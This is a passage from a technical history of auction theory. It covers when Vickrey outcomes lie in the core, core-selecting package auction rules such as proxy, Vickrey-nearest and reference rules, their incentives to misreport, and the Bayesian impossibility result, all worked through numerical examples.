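This condition means that a bidder adds no more value to a larger group than to a smaller one within it. Shapley and Shubik reported this property for buyers in the assignment market. It fails at values of 6, 7 and 9, because local 1 adds value to a group containing the global bidder only if local 2 is also in the group.

The Vickrey outcome is in the core for every set of participants if and only if bidder-submodularity holds. One direction of the proof uses the argument from the assignment market, in which bidders leave one at a time and each departure reduces the total value by at least that bidder's Vickrey payoff.

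For the other direction, suppose the property fails. If bidder i adds more to some larger group than to a smaller one, its contribution must rise at some point as the other members join one by one. So there is a group S that includes the seller, and a bidder j, for which

w(S + i + j) − w(S + j) > w(S + i) − w(S).

In an auction where only i, j and the members of S take part, the left-hand side is i's Vickrey payoff, and j's is w(S + i + j) − w(S + i). Adding j's payoff to both sides shows that i and j together receive more than w(S + i + j) − w(S). The members of S are left with less than w(S), so they would do better on their own.

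Under bidder-submodularity, any division that gives each bidder between zero and its Vickrey payoff, with the rest going to the seller, is also in the core. At values of 6, 7 and 9, the range of possible payments for one winner depends on what the other pays, unlike in the earlier assignment example.

The equivalence applies to every set of participants because the Vickrey outcome can be in the core with all bidders present but outside it when some are removed. Suppose two more bidders join the 6, 7 and 9 example, one valuing only A at 5 and the other valuing only B at 5. The original locals still win, but each now pays a Vickrey price of 5. The total of 10 exceeds the global bidder's 9, and the outcome is in the core. Without the newcomer who wants A, the total falls to 7, and without the one who wants B, it falls to 8. Both totals are below 9, so the outcome is outside the core in either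 case.

### Why substitutes are enough

The seller usually does not know the coalitional values in advance, so a condition on individual bidders is more useful. Items are substitutes for a bidder if raising the price of one item never makes the bidder drop another.

Ausubel and Milgrom explain intuitively why substitutes lead to bidder-submodularity. When a new bidder joins a group and takes some items, the others have fewer left, which affects them much like a rise in the price of those items. If the items are substitutes, the remaining items become more valuable to them. A larger group therefore gives up more value when it hands items to a newcomer, so the newcomer adds less to the total.

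Milgrom (2011), in *Substitute Goods and Multi-Item Auctions*, gives a shorter proof that uses prices. Let uᵢ(p) be the most that bidder i could gain by buying what it likes at item prices p. Raising the price of A costs the bidder money only as long as it keeps buying A. If the items are substitutes, a higher price for B can only make the bidder keep buying A for longer, so the rise in A's price costs it at least as much when B is expensive as when B is cheap. For any two price lists p and q, this means that

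uᵢ(max(p, q)) + uᵢ(min(p, q)) ≤ uᵢ(p) + uᵢ(q),

where max(p, q) takes the higher price for each item and min(p, q) takes the lower.

For a group S, let F(p, S) be the sum of all item prices plus the gains uᵢ(p) of the bidders in S. The group can create a total value of at most F(p, S), because bidder i values any package at no more than its price plus uᵢ(p). If p clears the market for S, the maximum value the group can create equals F(p, S). Market-clearing prices exist for every group when items are substitutes for all bidders.

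Take any two groups S and T that include the seller, and let p and q be prices that clear their markets. Write S ∪ T for everyone in either group and S ∩ T for those in both. Then

w(S ∪ T) + w(S ∩ T) ≤ F(max(p, q), S ∪ T) + F(min(p, q), S ∩ T) ≤ F(p, S) + F(q, T) = w(S) + w(T).

The middle step follows from comparing the two sides part by part. The item prices have the same total on both sides. For a bidder in both groups, the comparison follows from the substitutes inequality above. A bidder in only one group faces prices on the left that are at least as high as those on the right, so it gains no more on the left than on the right. The result becomes the definition of bidder-submodularity when we replace S with S + i and take T to be a larger group that contains S but not i. The Vickrey outcome is therefore in the core at every profile in which the items are substitutes for every bidder.

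### Why one bidder with complements is enough to break it

Ausubel and Milgrom also prove a converse. Suppose there are at least four possible bidders and one unit of each item, and bidders may have any additive valuation, in which a package is worth the sum of its items. If bidders may also have even one valuation that violates the substitutes condition, then the Vickrey outcome is outside the core for some profile of allowed valuations.

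Their 2001 draft has a simple construction for two items, in which the complementarity can be as small as one likes. In this version of it, bidder 1 values the pair at 2 more than the sum of its parts:

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B | Value of AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Bidders 2 and 3 win, for a total value of 13. If either were absent, the remaining bidders could create a value of 11, so bidder 2 pays 11 − 7 = 4 and bidder 3 pays 11 − 6 = 5. The seller receives 9, but bidder 1 would have paid up to 11 for both items. The shortfall of 2 equals the extra value that bidder 1 gets from having both items together. If that extra value were 0.02 and bidders 2 and 3 had values of 4.02 and 5.02, they would still pay 4 and 5, and revenue would be 0.02 too low.

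Milgrom's proof for any number of items uses additive bidders to stand in for prices. Suppose bidder 1 forms a group with the seller and an additive bidder who values the items at p. Giving bidder 1 an item means giving up the additive bidder's value for it, so the most the group can create is the sum of the prices in p plus u₁(p). If a second additive bidder with values q joins, the alternative use of each item is worth the higher of the two additive bidders' values, so max(p, q) replaces p.

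If bidder 1's valuation violates the substitutes condition, the inequality for u₁ fails at some p and q. If three additive bidders with values p, q and min(p, q) join the auction, the coalitional values violate bidder-submodularity in the same way. The Vickrey payoffs of the bidders with values p and q sum to more than the value the pair adds to the rest of the group, so the Vickrey outcome is outside the core.

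The running example is a case of this construction. The global bidder is bidder 1, local 1 is an additive bidder who values A at 6 and B at zero, and local 2 values A at zero and B at 7. The global bidder could gain 3 if prices equaled local 1's values and 2 if they equaled local 2's. It could gain 9 if both items were free and nothing at prices of 6 and 7. Since 9 + 0 is more than 3 + 2, the inequality fails. The example doesn't need the bidder with values min(p, q), because that bidder would value both items at zero.

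Switching to another truthful rule does not avoid the problem. An additive valuation stays additive as it shrinks to zero, so the uniqueness theorem applies to the additive rivals and fixes their payments at the Vickrey amounts. Goeree and Lien later showed that the same boundary holds for Bayesian equilibrium.

### Falling marginal values are not enough

Defining substitutes by demand is stricter than requiring falling marginal values, where an item adds less value to a larger package. Ausubel and Milgrom's 2001 draft defined substitutes by falling marginal values, and their 2006 chapter defined them by demand. The difference matters when there are three or more items.

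Suppose a firm needs 20 units of network capacity, each worth 1. Licences A and B supply 10 units each, and C supplies 20. If A costs 5, B costs 4 and C costs 10, the firm buys A and B, gaining 11. If A's price rises to 7, A and B together would gain only 9, so the firm buys C instead and gains 10. It drops B because A became more expensive, which violates the substitutes condition even though a licence never adds more value when the firm already has others.

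Now suppose three other bidders want one licence each. One values A at 7, one values B at 6 and one values C at 9. The efficient allocation gives C to the firm and A and B to the bidders who want them, for a total value of 33. The firm pays 9, the winner of A pays 3 and the winner of B pays 2, so the seller collects 14. The seller, the firm and the bidder who wants C have payoffs of 14, 11 and 0, which total 25. Together they could create 29 by giving A and B to the firm and C to the bidder who wants it, so the outcome is outside the core even though every bidder has falling marginal values.

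### The same boundary for manipulation and market-clearing prices

Ausubel and Milgrom show that, when all additive valuations are possible, the substitutes condition also determines whether the auction resists several kinds of manipulation. If every possible valuation satisfies the condition, no bidder can profit by using several names, losing bidders cannot profit by colluding, and an extra bidder never lowers revenue. If even one possible valuation violates it, each of these guarantees fails at some profile.

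Milgrom had proved in 2000 that the substitutes condition also determines whether market-clearing prices for individual items always exist. If all additive valuations are possible, such prices exist at every profile exactly when every possible valuation satisfies the condition. However, they can exist at a profile where the Vickrey outcome is outside the core. This happens at values of 6, 7 and 9, where prices of 4 for A and 5 for B clear the market.

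Conversely, the Vickrey outcome can be in the core even when no item prices clear the market. Suppose one bidder values only the pair, at 9, and another wants a single item and values either at 6. The first bidder should win both. To keep the second bidder from buying, each item would have to cost at least 6, but the first bidder will not pay 12 for the pair, so no item prices clear the market. In the Vickrey outcome, the first bidder pays 6 for the pair, and this outcome is in the core.

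### Profiles with complements where the Vickrey rule works

The converse concerns what a seller can guarantee over a whole domain. With complements, the Vickrey outcome may still be in the core at particular profiles. If the two locals' values are fixed at 6 and 7, the result depends on the global bidder's value:

| Global bidder's value | Winner | Vickrey revenue | Smallest revenue in the core |
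|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Locals | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | Locals | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | Locals | 11 | 12 |
| 15 | Global bidder | 13 | 13 |

In this three-bidder market, the Vickrey outcome is in the core when the global bidder wins, but whenever the local bidders beat a global bidder with a positive value, revenue is too low for the outcome to be in the core.

Other authors had noted that coalitional values can be bidder-submodular at some profiles even when individual bidders violate the substitutes condition. Ausubel and Milgrom warn that this can mislead auction designers, who typically have only partial knowledge of the values each bidder might have and cannot rule out unfavourable combinations. If the sets of possible values are reasonably large and include complements, the designer cannot be sure that the Vickrey outcome will be in the core.

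## 2002–2012: Core payments for reported values, with the smallest gain from misreporting

A seller whose bidders may see items as complements cannot guarantee both core outcomes and truthful bidding as a dominant strategy. Economists had usually treated incentives as a fixed requirement, like the number of items for sale. Day and Milgrom proposed treating them as one goal among several, because an incentive requirement rests on an imperfect theory of how people behave. A rule that lets bidders gain a little from lying might serve a seller better than the Vickrey rule, which removes that gain but may collect no revenue.

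Their evidence came from matching markets, such as those that assign doctors to hospitals. In field studies and laboratory experiments, participants abandoned mechanisms that produced unstable matches and kept using stable ones for much longer. Before 1998, the algorithm that matched American doctors to hospitals did not always make truthful reporting optimal for doctors, but few could have gained by lying, and trying was risky. Day and Milgrom acknowledge that this evidence covers only a few mechanisms and that auctions might turn out differently.

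This approach requires payments to be in the core for the reported values at every profile. The goal is to find the rule that meets this requirement and leaves bidders the least to gain from misreporting.

### Paying one's bid

In 1986 Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed the simplest core-selecting auction. Bidders submit sealed bids for packages, the seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays its bid. Ausubel and Milgrom note in *Ascending Proxy Auctions* that the Chilean government bought milk for its schools in a similar way.

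Suppose the bidders in the running example know one another's values, which are 6 and 7 for the local bidders and 9 for the global bidder. Local 1 bids 4, local 2 bids 5 and the global bidder bids 9. The local bids also total 9, and the seller breaks the tie in favour of the locals. Neither local can gain by changing its bid, because a lower bid would lose and a higher one would cost more. The payments of 4 and 5 are in the core for the true values.

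Without this knowledge, each local has to guess how little it can bid. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, observe that bidders who try to bid the minimum will often bid slightly too little. The auction then misses the efficient allocation. Day and Raghavan wanted a rule that penalised bidders less for bidding more than they needed to.

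### The ascending proxy auction

Ausubel and Milgrom's design, first published in 2002, has each bidder report its valuation to a proxy, which can be a computer program. The proxies then bid against one another in rounds:

1. Each proxy whose bidder is not currently winning makes a new bid. It chooses the bid that would give its bidder the highest payoff, according to the reported valuation, and never bids more than the reported value.
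2. The seller considers every bid made so far, including those from earlier rounds, and selects the combination with the highest total. It can accept at most one bid from each bidder.
3. The selected bidders become the provisional winners. The process repeats until no proxy makes a new bid, and the winners then pay their winning bids.

In the example, suppose that bids rise in steps of 1 and the seller keeps the current winners in a tie. All three proxies start at 1, so the locals lead with a total of 2. The global bidder's proxy then bids 3, the locals' proxies bid 2 each, and the lead keeps changing until the global bidder's proxy stops at 9 and the locals reach 5 each. The locals' total of 10 is above 9 only because the steps are large, and with very small steps each local pays about 4.5. If local 1 reported a value of 3, its proxy would stop there, and local 2 would have to pay 6.

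The outcome is always in the core for the reported values. By the end of the auction, each proxy has made every bid that its bidder would prefer to the final result. If the seller and some group of bidders all preferred another deal, their proxies would already have made the bids for it, and the seller would have accepted them.

However, the proxy auction can fail to produce the Vickrey outcome even when it is in the core. In an example by Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells a 10 MHz licence and a 20 MHz licence in each of two regions, East and West. Bidder 1 wants the two 10 MHz licences and values the pair at 10. Bidders 2 and 3 both want the two 20 MHz licences and value the pair at 20 and 25 respectively. Bidder 4 wants both East licences, bidder 5 wants both West licences, and each values its pair at 10.

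Bidders 1 and 3 should win, and their Vickrey payments are 0 and 20. These payments are in the core, because 20 is enough to match either bidder 2 or bidders 4 and 5 together. But while bidder 3's bid is still low, bidder 1's proxy may have to bid to help beat bidders 4 and 5. Competition from bidder 2 later pushes bidder 3's payment up to 20, which would have been enough to match bidders 4 and 5 without bidder 1's help, but bidder 1's earlier bid cannot come down.

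Lamy (2009), in *Ascending auctions*, proves that when coalitional values need not be bidder-submodular, no standard ascending auction always reaches a bidder-optimal core outcome under truthful bidding, even if the Vickrey outcome is always in the core. Giving winners a discount on the final prices solves this problem.

### How much a bidder can gain by misreporting

Day and Milgrom found that in every core-selecting auction, bidder i can earn at most its Vickrey payoff, whatever the other bidders report. This payoff is w(N) − w(N without i), where w is calculated from i's true values and the others' reported values.

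To see why, suppose bidder i makes some report, wins package x and pays p. The seller and the other bidders together receive p plus the other bidders' reported values for what they win. Adding i's true payoff, vᵢ(x) − p, gives the total value of this allocation, which is at most w(N). So if i earned more than its Vickrey payoff, the seller and the other bidders would receive less than they could create without i, and the outcome would not be in the core for the reported values.

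A bidder can reach this limit with a truncated bid, which lowers its reported value for every package by the same amount. The proof that no core-selecting rule is truthful used a reduction just below the bidder's Vickrey payoff. If the reduction equals that payoff, the best allocation in which the bidder wins ties with the best one in which it loses. Day and Milgrom assume that the bidder wins the tie, so it earns its full Vickrey payoff. In the example, local 1's Vickrey payoff is 4, so it bids 6 − 4 = 2. Together with local 2's bid of 7, this ties with the global bidder's 9. Local 1 wins the tie and pays 2 under any core-selecting rule.

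An honest bidder wins the same package under a core-selecting rule as under the Vickrey rule. The most it can gain by misreporting is therefore

its payment when it bids honestly − its Vickrey payment.

Day and Raghavan prove the upper limit in another way. Suppose a bidder could earn more than its Vickrey payoff by lying under the core-selecting rule. With the same lie under the Vickrey rule, the bidder would win the same package at the same price or less. It would then earn more than by bidding honestly, which is impossible under the Vickrey rule.

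The Vickrey payment is the same under every core-selecting rule, so a lower payment for a bidder means a smaller gain from lying. Day and Milgrom use this to compare rules, and say that a rule provides optimal incentives if, at every profile, no other core-selecting rule reduces one bidder's maximum gain without increasing another's. This holds exactly when the rule always selects a bidder-optimal core outcome. If the Vickrey outcome is in the core, such a rule selects it, and no bidder can gain by lying when the others are honest.

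### Why the total payment matters

There can be many bidder-optimal outcomes, and their total payments may differ. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with three items:

| Bidder | Package wanted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 |
| 2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | C | 10 |
| 4 | A and C, or B and C | 8 |

Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win, and their Vickrey payments are 0, 0 and 6. Because of bidder 4's offers, the winners of A and C must pay at least 8 together, and so must the winners of B and C. Two bidder-optimal outcomes satisfy these conditions:

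| Payments by bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Total payment | Largest gains from misreporting | Total of these gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 8 | 8 | 0, 0 and 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2 and 6 | 10 | 2, 2 and 0 | 4 |

Day and Milgrom's criterion does not rank the two outcomes, because moving from one to the other helps some bidders and hurts others. Day and Raghavan instead add up each bidder's gain from misreporting, calculated as if only that bidder lied. The sum equals total payments minus total Vickrey payments, so the core outcomes with the lowest total payment also have the lowest total gain. These outcomes form the minimum-revenue core. Prasad and colleagues later revised it to account for what a seller knows about bidders' values.

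The smallest possible gain may still be large. Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, mention experiments that simulated real sales. In some of these, the minimum-revenue core total was about ten times the Vickrey total. In such a case, the winners' individual gains from lying add up to about 90% of what they pay. Erdil and Klemperer also cite experiments by the economist Peter Cramton in which people typically bid truthfully despite such an incentive to lie.

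### Equilibria that reach the true core

Day and Milgrom also show how misreporting can lead to an outcome in the core for the true values. If every bidder lowers its reported values by its payoff in any given bidder-optimal core outcome for the true values, the reports form an equilibrium of every core-selecting auction, and the auction produces that outcome.

In the example, the payments 4 and 5 give each local a payoff of 2. Local 1 therefore bids 6 − 2 = 4, local 2 bids 7 − 2 = 5, and the global bidder bids its true value of 9. The core for these reports contains only one pair of payments, because neither local can pay more than its bid and the total must be at least 9. Every core-selecting auction, including pay-as-bid and proxy auctions, would therefore charge 4 and 5. Given local 2's bid of 5, local 1 must pay at least 4 to win, so it cannot get a payoff above 2.

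The same reasoning applies to any bidder-optimal outcome. If any winner paid even slightly less, some group that excludes that winner would object. The group can still object under the lowered reports, so no winner can reduce its payment by changing its report.

These equilibria require each bidder to know its equilibrium payoff, which depends on its rivals' values as well as its own. Bidders must also expect the same equilibrium. With values of 6, 7 and 9, each pair of payments totaling 9, from (2, 7) to (6, 3), corresponds to a different equilibrium. If local 1 aims to pay 2 and local 2 aims to pay 3, their bids total only 5, so the global bidder wins and the outcome is inefficient. When bidders know only their own values, their equilibrium bids need not produce an outcome in the true core.

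### The Vickrey-nearest rule

Every outcome in the minimum-revenue core leaves the same total gain from lying, so the seller needs another way to choose among them. Day and Cramton (2008), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, choose the core payments with the smallest sum of squared differences from a reference point, such as the Vickrey payments. Their method is the Vickrey-nearest rule when the seller chooses only from the minimum-revenue core and uses the Vickrey payments as the reference.

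In the example, the Vickrey payments are 2 and 3, which add up to 4 less than the required total of 9. The closest payments to these that total 9 add half the shortfall to each, so the locals pay 4 and 5. Each local can gain at most 2 by lying.

A winner's bid does not affect its own Vickrey payment, but it can affect what it pays under the Vickrey-nearest rule. If local 1 raises its bid from 6 to 7, local 2's Vickrey payment falls from 3 to 2, because local 2 now needs to add only 2 to beat the global bidder. The shortfall grows from 4 to 5, and half of the increase falls on local 1. As Fritsch and colleagues calculate, its payment rises from 4 to 4.5. If b₁ and b₂ are the locals' bids and the global bidder bids 9, local 1's payment is

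p₁ = (9 + b₁ − b₂) / 2,

as long as the locals win and neither bids more than 9. Local 1 therefore saves half of every reduction in its bid until the bid reaches 2, where it would be about to lose.

### Finding only the core constraints that matter

Computing core payments can be difficult because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of bidders. With 30 bidders, there are more than a billion groups. Day and Raghavan's method, called core constraint generation, looks for the groups that would object and ignores the rest. It works as follows:

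1. Find the efficient allocation for the reported values and compute the Vickrey payments, which are the first proposed payments.
2. Subtract each winner's current surplus, which is its bid minus its proposed payment, from all of its bids. Then find the combination of bids with the highest total.
3. If this total is more than the winners are due to pay, the bidders in that combination form the group with the strongest objection. Add a constraint that requires the winners outside the group to pay enough to remove it.
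4. Find new payments with the smallest total that satisfies all the constraints found so far, and return to step 2. Stop when no group has an objection.

The subtraction in step 2 is needed because a winner will join a rival group only if it does at least as well there as under the proposed outcome. The process ends because only finitely many constraints can be added.

In the running example, the first proposed payments are 2 and 3. The subtraction reduces the locals' bids to 2 and 3, so the global bidder's 9 is the highest total. This adds the constraint p₁ + p₂ ≥ 9, and the payments become 4 and 5. The locals' reduced bids are now 4 and 5, which add up to the global bidder's 9, so the process stops.

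Day and Raghavan also work through an example with three items and eight bidders, where bidders 1, 2 and 3 win. They choose among payments with the same total by minimizing the largest difference from a Vickrey payment.

| Proposed payments by bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Group with the strongest objection | New constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 | Bidders 3 and 4, offering 38 | Bidders 1 and 2 pay at least 28 |
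| 14, 14 and 10 | Bidders 2 and 5, offering 40 | Bidders 1 and 3 pay at least 26 |
| 16, 12 and 10 | None | None |

The offer of 38 includes the 10 that bidder 3 already pays, so the other two winners must cover the remaining 28. Eight bidders can form 255 groups, but the method needed only two constraints beyond the limits from bids and Vickrey payments. In another example with four bidders, the proxy auction took 3,100 rounds to reach a core outcome, while constraint generation took one adjustment.

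Finding the best combination of bids is computationally hard in general. Constraint generation reduces the number of times the auctioneer must solve this problem but doesn't make each instance easy.

In the eight-bidder example, charging 14, 14 and 12 instead of 16, 12 and 10 would reduce the largest gain from 6 to 4 but raise the total gain from 8 to 10. Day and Raghavan accept that the choice between minimising the largest gain and minimising the total is partly a matter of taste, but they argue for the smaller total because it discourages secret agreements. If the rule charged 14, 14 and 12, the winners could adjust their bids so that it charged 16, 12 and 10. Bidders 2 and 3 could each make a side payment of 1 to bidder 1 and still save 1. Bidders 1 and 2 would then be paying only 27 in total for items that bidder 4 would buy for 28, so the result would not be in the core.

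### Reference rules and small changes in a bid

Erdil and Klemperer question the usual measure of incentives, the maximum gain from misreporting. To get that gain, a bidder has to lower its bid almost to the point where it would lose, so a small change in a rival's bid could make it lose the item. A slight reduction is much safer. If a bidder lowers its bid by a small amount e, its payment usually falls in proportion to e. The probability that the reduction makes it lose the item is also roughly proportional to e, and the profit it would then give up is at most e. The expected loss is therefore proportional to e², which is much smaller than the expected saving.

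They propose that a winner's payment should depend as little as possible on its own bid. Under their reference rules, winners pay the minimum-revenue core payments closest to a reference point that the seller sets without using the winners' bids. The seller may use the losing bids, so in the example it can set the reference for each local at 4.5, half the global bidder's bid of 9. The locals then pay 4.5 each.

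| Rule | Payments by the locals | Largest gains from misreporting | Change in local 1's payment if it bids 7 instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 6 and 7 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| Vickrey-nearest | 4 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Reference of 4.5 each | 4.5 and 4.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0 |

The total gain is 4 under both the Vickrey-nearest rule and the reference rule. Under the reference rule, however, local 1 saves nothing unless it bids below 4.5. It can still save 2.5 by bidding just above 2, but only by accepting the risk of cutting its bid that far.

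A winner again has an incentive to change its bid slightly when its value is below its reference payment. If local 1's value were 4, the reference rule would charge it 4 and local 2 would pay 5. Local 1 would save the full amount of any small reduction in its bid, compared with half under the Vickrey-nearest rule. Local 2's payment would not depend on its own bid, so the total incentive for small changes would be the same under both rules.

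Erdil and Klemperer prove a more general result for two items when each bidder wants A, B or the pair. There is always a reference rule under which bidders' total incentive to make small changes to their bids is no higher than under the Vickrey-nearest rule, whatever the values. The seller may need to know something about the likely values to set the best reference payments.

No core-selecting rule removes the incentive to misreport in every market. In *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Abhishek and Hajek (2012) prove that for any such rule and any number of winners k > 1, there is a market in which some winner's payment rises at least 1 − 1/k times as fast as its bid.

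For example, suppose two locals and a global bidder all bid 9. The locals must pay at least 9 in total, so at least one pays 4.5 or more. If that local lowered its bid towards zero, it would still win, ignoring ties, and its payment would fall towards zero too. Its payment therefore rises by at least 4.5 as its bid rises by 9, an average rate of at least one half. With three locals who each bid 4.5, the same argument gives a rate of two thirds.

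Core payments can still reward a bidder for using several names. In an example by Erdil and Klemperer, three bidders each value one unit at 6, and a fourth values all three units at 12. Under the Vickrey-nearest rule, the three winners pay 4 each. Two of them together pay 8, but if they merged, the merged firm would pay 9. A firm with those combined values could therefore save 1 by bidding under two names. Day and Milgrom's limit still holds, because 8 is more than the merged firm's Vickrey payment of 6.

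### Does revenue always rise with bids?

Day and Milgrom's claim that the smallest core revenue never falls when bids rise turned out to be wrong. Erdil and Klemperer give a counterexample with two items and two bidders:

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B | Value of AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 wins B. Each values adding the other's item at 1, so each pays 1 and the Vickrey outcome is in the core. If bidder 1 raises its bid for A to 3 and leaves its other bids unchanged, its bids imply that adding B is worth nothing to it. Bidder 2 then pays nothing, and total revenue falls from 2 to 1. If bidder 2 also raises its bid for B to 3, revenue falls to zero. Two winners could therefore lower their payments by agreeing to bid more.

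Day and Milgrom's proof relied on the fact that higher bids can increase what rival groups can offer, which tightens the core constraints. But higher winning bids also increase the total value w(N), which loosens those constraints.

*Core-selecting package auctions: a comment on revenue-monotonicity* (Lamy, 2010) shows that with three or more items and no restriction on bidders' values, no auction that always selects bidder-optimal core outcomes is revenue-monotone. The property holds with only two items or when coalitional values are bidder-submodular. Revenue monotonicity usually means that adding a bidder never lowers revenue. This is weaker than requiring that a higher bid never lower revenue. The two-item example violates only the stronger requirement, because both bidders are present throughout. With three or more items, even a rule that charges the smallest core total cannot guarantee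 that a seller will never gain by disqualifying a bidder.

A bidder can sometimes lower its payment under the Vickrey-nearest rule by bidding more than its true value. Fritsch and colleagues study auctions in which each bidder wants a single known package. They prove that overbidding cannot lower a bidder's payment in these auctions when there are at most three winners, or when one core constraint implies all the others, as in the example with values of 6, 7 and 9.

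### Use by governments

Governments adopted these rules before economists had settled such questions. By 2009 the United Kingdom and other European countries had used core-selecting auctions to sell radio spectrum, and they usually chose the Vickrey-nearest rule. In most of these sales, bidders first responded to rising prices for individual licences, which gave them information about demand. They then submitted final package bids, from which the auctioneer computed the core payments. The United States planned to sell airport landing slots with a core-selecting auction but cancelled the sale.

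The Vickrey-nearest rule remained common despite the criticism. Erdil and Klemperer (2017) describe its theoretical justification as weak when the minimum-revenue core contains more than one outcome. In *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022) call it the rule most commonly used in practice. Their computer search, however, found core-selecting rules that did better on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

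Day and Milgrom recall that New Zealand officials lost their jobs over second-price spectrum auctions in which the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second-highest. Core pricing would not have raised the payments, because when a seller auctions a single item and bidders are honest, the second-highest bid is already the lowest payment in the core.

The Vickrey rule produced payments of zero in the US auction of 2016–17, and core pricing would have raised them only slightly. The lowest core payment, just enough to cover Dish Network's rejected bid, was about 2% of what T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular had offered.

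## 2009–2016: The impossibility survives a weaker notion of incentives

The direct proof that no core-selecting rule is truthful defines truthfulness as honesty being a best choice whatever the other bidders report. A seller might settle for a weaker requirement, Bayesian equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy only has to do best on average. The auction could run over several rounds or charge winners their bids, as long as the equilibrium outcome was always in the core for the true values.

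This weaker requirement allows many more auctions, because the Vickrey rule is no longer the only efficient one. But Goeree and Lien showed, in a 2009 working paper published in 2016, that when bidders' values are independent, any auction whose equilibrium outcomes are always in the true core gives every participant the same payoff as the Vickrey rule. None of the additional auctions can therefore guarantee core outcomes unless the Vickrey rule does too.

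### The right average revenue, but not the core

In an earlier example, two bidders competed for one item in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. That auction is efficient and has the right average revenue, but its outcome is often outside the core. Suppose the bidders' independent values are now uniform between 0 and 1. Each still bids half its value, because against a rival who does so, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability 2b, and its expected payoff of 2b(v − b) is highest when b is v/2.

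A winner with value v pays v/2. Under the Vickrey rule it would pay the rival's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and v and so also averages v/2. In both auctions, a bidder with value v expects a payoff of v²/2, and the seller expects revenue of 1/3.

But the payments differ at particular profiles. A bidder with value 0.8 always pays 0.4 when it wins. If the loser's value is 0.6, the seller and the loser would both gain from a sale at 0.5, so the outcome is outside the core. If the loser's value is 0.2, the outcome is in the core, and the winner pays 0.2 more than under the Vickrey rule. The loser's value is above 0.4 half the time, so the outcome is outside the core at half of all profiles.

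The first-price auction matches the average Vickrey payment by charging less than the Vickrey payment against strong rivals and more against weak ones. A core-selecting auction cannot do this, because its payments are at least the Vickrey payment at every profile. If the winner ever paid more than the Vickrey payment, no lower payment at another profile could offset the excess.

### The proof

Goeree and Lien turn this observation into a general proof. Suppose an auction has an equilibrium whose outcome is in the true core at every profile of true values. Let dᵢ be bidder i's Vickrey payoff minus its payoff in this auction, where both payoffs depend on the profile.

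No core outcome gives bidder i more than its Vickrey payoff of w(N) − w(N without i), so dᵢ is never negative.

The next step is to show that dᵢ is zero on average. Fix bidder i's valuation v and scale it by a number t between 0 and 1, as in the proof of Holmström's theorem. That proof held the rivals' reports fixed, whereas this one averages over the rivals' possible values. Let U(t) be the bidder's expected equilibrium payoff when its valuation is tv, and let X(t) be the average value, measured by v, of the packages it then wins. A bidder at t could bid as if it were at s, which would give it an expected payoff of U(s) + (t − s)X(s). In equilibrium no such imitation can pay, so the same steps as before give

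U(1) − U(0) = ∫₀¹ X(t) dt.

Core outcomes are efficient, so the core-selecting auction allocates the items as the Vickrey auction does if both break ties the same way. X(t) is therefore the same in both auctions. U(0) is zero in both, because a bidder who values everything at zero has a Vickrey payoff of zero, and its core payoff cannot be negative or exceed its Vickrey payoff. So U(1) is also the same in both auctions, and dᵢ averages zero.

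A quantity that is never negative and averages zero is zero, except possibly on a set of profiles with probability zero. Every bidder therefore gets its Vickrey payoff at almost every profile. The seller gets the rest of w(N), so its revenue also matches the Vickrey revenue.

When values vary continuously, a Vickrey outcome that is outside the core at one profile is also outside it at nearby profiles. For example, if the two locals' values are close to 6 and 7 and the global bidder's is close to 9, the locals' Vickrey payments still total less than the global bidder's value. Goeree and Lien assume that every such neighbourhood has a positive probability, so the failures have positive probability too. A core-selecting auction would have to match the Vickrey payoffs there, which is impossible because those payoffs are not in the core.

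The proof uses only a few of the core's conditions: the outcome must be efficient, nobody may receive a negative payoff, and no group of everyone except one bidder can do better on its own. The Vickrey outcome always meets these conditions. When it is outside the core, any group that objects must therefore leave out at least two bidders. At values of 6, 7 and 9, for example, the seller and the global bidder object, and their group leaves out the other two bidders.

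### How much the bidders must earn

A market with two locals and a global bidder shows the size of the conflict. Suppose all values are independent and uniform, between 0 and 10 for each local and between 0 and 20 for the global bidder. In an efficient auction, a local with value t wins when the global bidder's value is below t plus the other local's value, which happens with probability (5 + t)/20. Integrating this probability from 0 to 6 shows that a local with value 6 must expect a payoff of 2.4. Each local's expected payoff, averaged over its possible values, must be about 2.08, so the two together must expect about 4.17.

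In the core, the seller must receive at least the global bidder's value whenever the locals win. The locals can therefore share at most the amount by which their combined value exceeds the global bidder's. This amount averages about 2.92, counting it as zero when they lose, so no way of dividing the payment between the locals can give them an average total of 4.17.

An information rent is the payoff that a participant must receive because of what it privately knows. Goeree and Lien use this idea to compare their result with Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem. In that theorem, one seller privately knows what it would cost to give up an item, and one buyer privately knows what the item is worth. If the possible costs and values overlap, both sides are free to walk away, and nobody provides a subsidy, then no arrangement can guarantee efficient trade in a Bayesian equilibrium.

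Suppose the cost and the value are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A buyer with value v should trade whenever the cost is below v, which happens with probability v, so it must expect a payoff of at least v²/2. This averages 1/6 over all values of v, and the seller must also expect at least 1/6 on average. The average gain from trade is only 1/6, half of what the two must receive. Vickrey's marketing agency needed a subsidy for the same reason.

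In the auction, the seller is known to place no value on the items, so it needs no information rent, and the Vickrey rule achieves efficient trade without a subsidy. But the bidders' information rents limit how much the seller can collect, and this limit can be lower than what the core requires. When bidders also have items to sell, efficient trade can require a subsidy, and the seller's revenue can still fall short of what the core requires.

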